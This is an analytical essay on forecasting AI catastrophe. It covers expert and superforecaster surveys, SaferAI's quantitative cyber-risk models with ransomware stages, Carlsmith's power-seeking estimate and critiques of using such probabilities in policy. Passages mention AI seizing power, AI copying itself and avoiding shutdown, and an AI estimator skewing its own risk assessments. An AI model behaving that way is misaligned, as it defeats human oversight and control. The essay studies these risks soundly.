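Few participants changed their minds in four months, although the organisers paid people to be persuasive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. But people without this bias would show the same contrast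 between short-run and long-run forecasts if they expected the danger to arrive with much more capable AI.

Participants gave their own explanations in the comments on the announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and another doubted that written threads suited such complex topics. A third commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

Recruitment probably affected the numbers as well. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to existential risk, according to a passage from the report quoted in the same discussion. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, so some of the gap may reflect a general view of how fragile the world is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing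 Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on questions resolved by mid-2025, so track records haven't settled which group to believe.

### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

Some readers of the tournament results thought the two sides had never properly engaged. So in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in pairs, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

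The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the human population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
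| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Lohn's figures of 0.1% and 25% are the starting medians. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public were giving AI after GPT-4's release, so the debate itself may have changed estimates even less than the table suggests.

No pooling method could turn these answers into a consensus. At the start, every sceptic gave a probability of 3% or lower and every concerned participant gave 4% or higher. The median of all 22 answers would therefore have been 3.5%, halfway between the sceptics' highest answer and the concerned group's lowest, and the mean would have been about 14.5%. Both figures depend on the organisers' decision to invite equal numbers from each side.

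Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two groups' estimates, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years explained little of it. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

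The two groups differed much more about timing. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and added harms such as a halving of the population, the medians were much closer, at 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

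That question changed both the horizon and the harm, so the change in answers can't be attributed to time alone. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The sceptics evidently thought mass death much more likely than extinction, partly because killing everyone is hard.

The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence, a difference that more discussion might not resolve. Concerned participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

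Advocates of probabilities still considered the exercise useful because it showed how far apart people were and which questions were worth investigating. Even a large gap between estimates may not matter for some decisions. One participant argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high".

### The 2026 panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys a broader group every month. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists, whose answers they compare with those of superforecasters and the public. They weight the experts' answers to correct for differences between those who joined and those they invited, though they can't correct for every difference. Members of this broader panel also spend less time on their answers than participants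 in the 2023 project, who gave it many hours. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

In Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

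Both experts and superforecasters thought that, if such an event happened, there was a 50% chance it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying by the experts' 62% probability of the event gives about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products.

The 16% is surprisingly low next to the 21.5% chance that experts in the Delphi study gave to a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone by 2030. That study set the same financial threshold but required a million deaths instead of 50, so its event should be less likely. Several differences might explain why its estimate is higher. The Delphi experts assumed no new safety measures, could count political and social harms, and may have added up losses over five years. The study also averaged their answers, which gives very high estimates more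 influence than a median does.

In Wave 9, experts answered a separate question about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered it under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while with rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

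| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

Such conditional forecasts separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous fast improvement would be, which a single number combines. Suppose two people accept the forecasts for 2100 and, for simplicity, consider only these two scenarios. If one gives rapid progress a 25% chance, their estimate of the overall risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If the other gives it a 75% chance, their estimate is 8%. They differ only about the speed of progress, which they will be able to check by 2030.

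The panel's own probabilities for the scenarios are less helpful. Murphy and colleagues report that in an early wave, experts on average gave 23% to rapid progress, 28% to slow progress and the rest to a moderate scenario. But the question asked them to predict how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute later revised its report after a critic pointed out an error in the framing. So the 23% isn't a safe weight for the 10% forecast.

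Wave 9 also asked about catastrophe from any cause, a comparison that Vasco Grilo said the Delphi study lacked. With rapid progress, the median expert put that risk at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

A conditional forecast doesn't show what would happen if governments slowed AI down. Experts may expect rapid progress mainly if companies race each other and regulators don't intervene, and those conditions could themselves be dangerous. Slowing progress without changing those conditions might then reduce the risk by much less than a factor of five. In their written explanations, though, both optimists and pessimists thought speed itself raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt.

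## The case for probabilities built from models

A forecaster who gives an AI-enabled cyberattack a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage might doubt that attackers would try it, that they would get in, or that the damage would be so large. The forecast alone doesn't show which. Risk modellers ask about each part separately and calculate the overall probability from the answers, so a critic who thinks 5% is too low can point to the input that looks wrong.

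SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed one of the leading methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numbers make a model easier to correct. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its builders should review it, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is hard to refute. New evidence can also change one part of an estimate without changing the rest. For example, a trial of whether AI helps beginners write malware is relevant to only one step of an attack.

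A probability from a risk model can also be compared with safety limits in other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. An AI company can't show that it meets such a limit by rating an AI model "Low". Regulators couldn't simply copy aviation's figure, because a million copies of an AI agent running nonstop would log 8.76 billion hours a year, and one failure per billion hours would mean almost nine failures a year.

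### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. SaferAI's suggested categories allow 560 combinations. The researchers kept nine, favouring attacks that have been common and that AI seemed likely to help with. In one, skilled criminals break into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its internet-facing software, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

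The second step is to split the scenario into parameters:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers split the chance of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. In the third step they estimated a baseline, the risk if attackers got no useful help from AI, from incident reports, industry surveys and an expert's review. These are their figures for the ransomware scenario, leaving out two preparatory stages that they assumed always succeed:

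| Stage of the attack | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 90% | 80% to 100% |
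| Sending the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 60% to 90% |

The values in the middle column multiply to a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. With ten criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the baseline is 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

The researchers checked this against known criminal earnings. Their figures imply ransom income of about $2.1 million per group. If everyone in the ransomware business earned at the same rate per person, the world total would be around $600 million, not far from the $813 million the research firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the ransom figures, but most of the modelled damage is victims' recovery costs, which the check doesn't cover.

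For the fourth step, the researchers needed indicators, or measurements of an AI system that might predict how much it helps attackers. They chose two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Some parts of an attack match these benchmarks only loosely. For example, neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, so the researchers used Cybench for it, partly because its cryptography tasks give some idea of how well AI could help to encrypt a victim's files.

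Next, experts estimated the uplift, or how much each parameter would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. With ten parameters and five levels of difficulty, each expert had 50 estimates to make, each with a lowest and highest plausible value and a level of confidence. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine discussed their first answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and then revised them.

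Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers into a distribution of annual damage. Each trial drew all its values from one expert's answers, so that one expert's pessimism about a parameter wasn't mixed with a different expert's optimism about another.

### Language models as estimators

The nine experts covered only the scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented specialists, such as a "red team operator" who attacks companies' systems to test their defences.

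They compared the language model's answers with the human ones on the scenario that both had estimated. For probabilities, the model was within 6% of the humans on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because these gaps multiply, the increase in total risk that the humans expected was in some cases more than ten times what the model's answers implied.

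Murray and his colleagues also found that the language model could distinguish hard benchmark tasks from easy ones, and that it adjusted its estimates sensibly when they described a stronger attacker or a better-defended target. Its answers resembled those of one of two groups of human experts. But it sometimes gave a lower risk for more capable AI, which makes little sense when the more capable system can do everything the weaker one can. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline.

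None of these checks shows that the estimates are accurate, since people and language models could make the same mistake. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the report of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity. A language model that estimates the danger of AI is the same kind of system it is assessing, and a more capable one might skew its answers.

For the ransomware scenario with the best AI of October 2025, the language model's answers gave estimated annual damage of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion (5th to 95th percentile). The top is about 200 times the bottom. For an AI system that solves every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. Further improvement in AI can't change the risk model's estimate, because its indicators are already at their maximum.

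The estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most for phishing by amateurs. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall looks like an artefact of the model's ranges. These were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ones, which removed some of the very costly outcomes that had raised the baseline average.

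Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The comparisons between factors may be more useful. No single factor accounted for most of the change across the nine scenarios. So a policy that only made attacks less likely to succeed would not address the risk from more attackers and more attempts.

### When steps depend on each other

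Multiplying the average chances of success at each step works only if the steps are independent. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 30% of the time. The average is 60%, so an attack with five steps seems to have a 7.8% chance of success (0.6⁵). The true figure is almost 30%, almost four times as high, because skill affects every step and the skilled half complete all five 59% of the time.

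A modeller can correct this by asking experts how likely an attack is to pass each step, assuming it has passed the earlier ones. In the example, an attacker who has passed the first step is probably one of the skilled ones, so the chance of passing the second is 75% rather than 60%. SaferAI words its questions this way, but the correction works only if experts adjust their answers enough.

Bayesian networks offer a more explicit solution. They are diagrams in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. The attacker's skill would be one node, with arrows to all five steps. When an attacker passes the first step, the network raises the probability that they are skilled, which in turn raises the probability that they will pass each later step.

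*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks to estimate whether a threat has crossed a level at which a regulator should act, for example by demanding an audit. The networks include defences as well as attacks, and the case study is phishing. SaferAI's method also uses a Bayesian network, simplified to have fewer links between variables. For example, it doesn't connect the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals.

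Each arrow added to a Bayesian network increases the number of probabilities it needs. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, one for each combination of causes, and experts would have to supply most of them by judgment. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe

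The best-known estimate of this kind for a larger catastrophe uses no simulation at all. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the danger that AI systems seize power by 2070 into six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
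| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to about 10%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 contest run by a philanthropic fund, reports finding no published account of which steps had changed. Without one, readers can't tell which steps to dispute, and this weakens the main advantage of a step-by-step estimate. The change may have been small at every step. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, for instance from 40% to 46%, would double the total.

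Critics worry that long chains produce low numbers almost automatically. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". In a standard example, the forecaster Nate Silver estimated in 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by giving him a 50% chance at each of six hurdles, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is stronger than expected and should have a better than even chance at the fifth, just as an attacker who has passed the first step is probably skilled.

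People are also reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 99%. Ten steps at 95% each give a combined probability of about 60%, while ten at 99% give about 90%. So a modeller with no unusual view about AI can halve or double a result by changing the number of steps and being slightly more or less cautious at each one.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct, and not splitting a scenario into steps has its own danger, because a vivid scenario can seem likely until someone lists everything it requires. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* surveyed 42 people, mostly not experts, on the probability that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe once human-level AI has been invented. It also asked them for the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The average direct answer was 23.2%, and the product of the average probabilities for the steps was 18.7%. For the 14 who considered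 themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question lowered both estimates, but not drastically. Respondents who saw both questions may have tried to make their answers agree.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

The essay's headline estimate is much lower, about 1.6%, although it uses the same survey. The fund's central estimate was 15%, and it had given 3% as an example of a figure that would greatly change its plans.

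A smaller example shows how the same beliefs can give such different numbers. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and we think each is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or of 50%. There are three possible results:

| Probabilities of the two steps | Chance of this case | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1% | 25% | 0.01% |
| One 1%, the other 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
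| Both 50% | 25% | 25% |

The mean of the last column, weighted by the middle one, is about 6.5%. An analyst could instead take the geometric mean for each step, √(1% × 50%) ≈ 7.1%, and multiply the two to get 0.5%, which is also the median. One low step makes the product low, so low results are more common than high ones. The mean comes almost entirely from the one case in four where both steps are likely.

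The 1.6% in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* resembles the 0.5% here. The essay, whose slogan is "means are misleading", takes a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used to study why we see no aliens and applies it to the spread of survey answers. The 1.6% is a typical outcome of that calculation. On this basis the essay concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

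The objection is that the probability of catastrophe is the mean, 6.5%, rather than the typical outcome, 0.5%. Someone with the beliefs in the table should pay up to 6.5 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $6.5 billion, but a government that used 0.5% would put it at $500 million. The fund needed the mean because it had to decide how much to spend before learning whether the risk was high or low. The essay's advice to spend more on finding that out is sensible with either number.

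The mean also depends on whether the steps are correlated. If the two steps in the example are always either both 1% or both 50%, the mean nearly doubles, to 12.5%. That could happen if one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to align AI, affects both. It could also happen among survey respondents, if people who worry about one step worry about the rest. This may partly explain why the direct answers in the survey were higher than the products.

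The essay acknowledges that its conclusion holds only if a catastrophe requires every step to happen. If either of the two events would be enough, the same uncertainties give a median of 50.5%, which is now higher than the mean of 44.5%. Whether an AI catastrophe requires a series of events or could happen in any of several ways is an empirical question that the choice of average can't settle.

### Missing pathways and the nuclear precedent

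Carlsmith's chain describes only one route to catastrophe, and SaferAI's nine scenarios are a small sample of possible cyberattacks. Modellers can add a "leak" term, a probability for all the causes they have left out, like the row for "other" scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity. Its scenarios also favour familiar attacks, so they could miss something new, such as an AI worm that spreads among self-driving cars.

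Other simplifications could make the estimate for a single scenario too high, even if the total across all scenarios is too low. The cyber study assumes that attackers get around all of an AI company's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their methods in response.

More detail in a model doesn't necessarily help. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert judging whether state hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about break-ins. A modeller who replaces that judgment with a list of techniques will miss some. Different experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer, so their combined numbers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

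Nuclear engineers faced similar problems fifty years ago. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. Fault trees trace a failure back to its causes, and event trees follow an initial fault forward to its possible outcomes. The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

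Critics doubted that the analysts had thought of everything, or had allowed enough for a single cause disabling several safety systems at once. In the year of the study, a worker using a candle to check for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled several safety systems. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but found that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The Commission announced in January 1979 that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

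Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. With about 70 American reactors running, the study's figure implied that meltdowns would occur nearly 300 years apart on average. A single accident can't refute such an estimate, but the study's trees proved more reliable than its overall figure. They had shown that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Regulators relied on the method much more after the accident.

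The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging for AI. Nuclear analysts could count how often pumps and valves failed, and a reactor has a fixed design with a limited number of ways to fail. AI modellers have little data on individual steps, and the systems they study can do many different things and change every few months.

### What the 2026 workshop left open

Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop's participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. Flood modellers can compare their predictions with flood records, but validating a model of AI catastrophe that way would require waiting for the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent.

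Researchers can test parts of a model by giving novice hackers a task with and without AI and comparing the difference with the model's estimate for that step. SaferAI hopes to register its predictions before such trials. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones change the result, although a model that passes this test can still be wrong. Data on real attacks will be harder to use, because AI systems and attackers' methods change at the same time, and victims often don't know whether the attackers used AI.

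The participants also didn't settle which type of model suits which risk, how much detail the data can support, or how many scenarios are enough. They agreed that a new AI model or a new kind of attack should prompt an update, but not on how often to update. Some wanted AI companies to build the first version of each risk model and outsiders to challenge it. Outsiders would need the details to do that, but publishing a detailed plan of attack could help attackers.

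Participants agreed more widely that the field needs several models of the same risk, as in climate science. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ tenfold even if both predict that one safeguard would prevent more harm than another. That comparison may be all a company needs to choose between the safeguards, but a regulator enforcing a limit like aviation's needs to know much more. Many participants' concerns about coverage implied that current models give something close to a lower bound, and a low lower bound can't show that a risk is acceptably small.

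## The case against using probabilities of AI catastrophe in policy

A government could also decline to use such probabilities at all. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this was his personal view, not the company's. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable" on British television, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

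Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts, and they largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. But they argue that nobody has justified any particular probability of extinction by AI in a way that should persuade a sceptic. They see only three possible justifications: past frequencies, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgment.

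### Past frequencies

The choice of comparison class, or reference class, matters little to a car insurer. Using a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argues that a Greek exit could still be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

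People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things we don't know. One reader of AI as Normal Technology proposed encounters between unequally developed peoples, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. But that class is relevant only if AI becomes both more capable than people and separate from them, which is much of what forecasters are trying to estimate.

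In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasts without a clear reference class. Hickman cites the analyst James Acton, who compares forecasting nuclear war to predicting the 2024 US election from only the results before 1804. Acton thinks people should try anyway, because they learn by asking what would raise or lower the odds.

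Hickman imagines someone who puts AI extinction at one in a million and would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are incoherent because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the original estimate should have been at least ten times higher. The error helps Hickman's case, since nobody could have caught it if the beliefs had been stated as "very unlikely" and "unlikely". But coherent numbers can still be wrong, and this defence doesn't supply the missing reference class.

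Hickman also points to Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, about two weeks before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this example because they think forecasting works for geopolitics, but they doubt that the skill carries over to forecasting human extinction from AI.

### Theory

A good theory can make up for a lack of precedents. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones, and physics relates an impact's energy to how often it happens. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust it would take to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it matches the brain's,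 but that assumption is shaky, and the estimate wouldn't help predict whether people would lose control.

Extrapolating without a theory can go badly wrong even with plenty of data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the chance of an attack falls steadily as the number of deaths rises. Extending that trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The trend holds across three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation extends it across seven more. The trend's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the 50 years. Across seven orders of magnitude, raising the exponent from 1.5 to 3 lowers the estimated probability by a factor of 10^(7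 × 1.5), or about 30 billion.

Another reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out that forecasts of AI catastrophe have no clear "no safety work" case to compare a policy with, a problem the essay had missed. An asteroid forecast can leave out efforts to deflect the asteroid, so it shows what would happen if nobody acted. But AI companies work on controlling their models anyway, because customers want models that do as they're told. Forecasters could count only the safety work that is profitable, but they would still have to agree on how much that is.

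### Judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations from the 2022 forecasting tournament and found speculation that anyone might offer. For example, forecasters speculated that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. They also deny that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at estimating very rare events.

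Several of titotal's eight reasons help explain why such guesses differ by orders of magnitude. One is that the guesses have no natural limits. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still rule out 10,000 and 20 billion, but nothing similar limits a guess about extinction by bioterrorism.

Misplaced humility leads people to guess probabilities that are too high. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes, feels that 99% confidence in anything would be arrogant, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's guess is 700 times too high. For AI catastrophe, there is no comparable scientific estimate to check such a guess against.

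Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The median public estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when a survey asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. People's estimates also influence each other. If a prominent thinker puts a new danger at 5%, others may settle near 5% out of deference, and newcomers then see a consensus.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal commitment to the safety movement. They don't discuss reasons for underestimation because, they say, people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That may be fair in a political argument, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. titotal mentions that people tend to expect the future to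 resemble the present, which would bias estimates downwards. Multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of steps can also make estimates too low.

### Pseudo-quantification

In their essay's subtitle, Narayanan and Kapoor accuse forecasters of laundering speculation through "pseudo-quantification". They argue that experts express a vague fear as a precise-looking number, which leaves policymakers with the same vague fear but the impression that a calculation supports it. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% chance of doom as a techno-optimist's estimate, a label Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve for figures about a thousand times lower.

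Valentine (2026) concedes much of this case in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often state their beliefs as probabilities. Most probabilities that the public meets, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure, so a listener who hears 20% from an AI researcher will reasonably assume that this one does too. Valentine compares the researcher to a financial adviser who says a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed.

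Hickman objects that dropping the numbers brings back the vagueness of probability words. A reader of AI as Normal Technology adds that "extremely unlikely" can cover both 2% and 0.0001%. A homeowner would insure against the first and ignore the second. Forecasters could answer much of the criticism of their estimates by publishing each number with an explanation of how they got it, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask them to do.

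Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about how people use a probability once they have it. For example, Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they save more than eight million lives in expectation. Nobody could measure whether the cut was 0.1 or 0.0001 percentage points, and the smaller cut would save only about eight thousand. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability would justify almost any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison doesn't fit Hubinger, however, because a 10% chance of losing everyone now alive would be a top priority even without counting future generations.

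### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts AI because of a forecast must therefore be able to explain the forecast to the people the restriction burdens. Someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because listeners can ignore the tip, but people can't ignore a ban on openly releasing AI models. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill thought the government was exceeding its authority.

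Most replies don't address whether officials can justify their estimates to other people. Hickman shows that forecasts can be useful for thinking and communicating, but a forecast can be useful to an official without justifying a ban to anyone else. Some readers replied, correctly, that refusing to state a number leaves an implicit one in place. That is a good reason for officials to state their assumptions, but it doesn't justify the estimates they use.

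A better answer to the legitimacy argument starts from the people exposed to the risk. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, distrusts the forecasts as much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, and takes their spread as a sign that "we are clueless". But in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), Véliz also says that the people who bear most of the risk don't make the decisions, and draws a parallel with bankers before the 2008 crisis. If a company's work may endanger everyone, the public can demand a justification from the company too. Some reasonable people also reject the belief that the work is safe enough.

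Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state needs a stronger reason to forbid something than to permit it. This principle seems right for publishing encryption software, one of their historical examples, but less obviously right for activities that could kill bystanders. Aviation regulators make manufacturers prove that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, although they can justify this requirement with a long record of crashes.

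### Policies that don't need a probability

The two authors still want governments to act. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Their 2025 essay groups these under "resilience" and includes early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) adds security testing for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. They oppose licences for building powerful AI and bans on open models, which they think would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

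Many of the essay's readers objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI development as well as the case for it. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that they would probably increase the risk, yet they assert both in the 2024 essay. One reader asked whether policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under uncertainty, likewise warns that "delay carries its own risks".

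Narayanan and Kapoor run into this problem in their 2025 essay when they discuss open models. They concede that promoting open models might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but still recommend that governments do so cautiously and prepare to change course. Suppose openness is worth $10 billion if AI stays controllable and costs $10 trillion if it doesn't. The advice then makes sense only if the probability of losing control is below about 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation, since they think nobody knows the benefits or the costs either. But to give this advice, they still have to judge that loss of control is unlikely enough to justify the risk.

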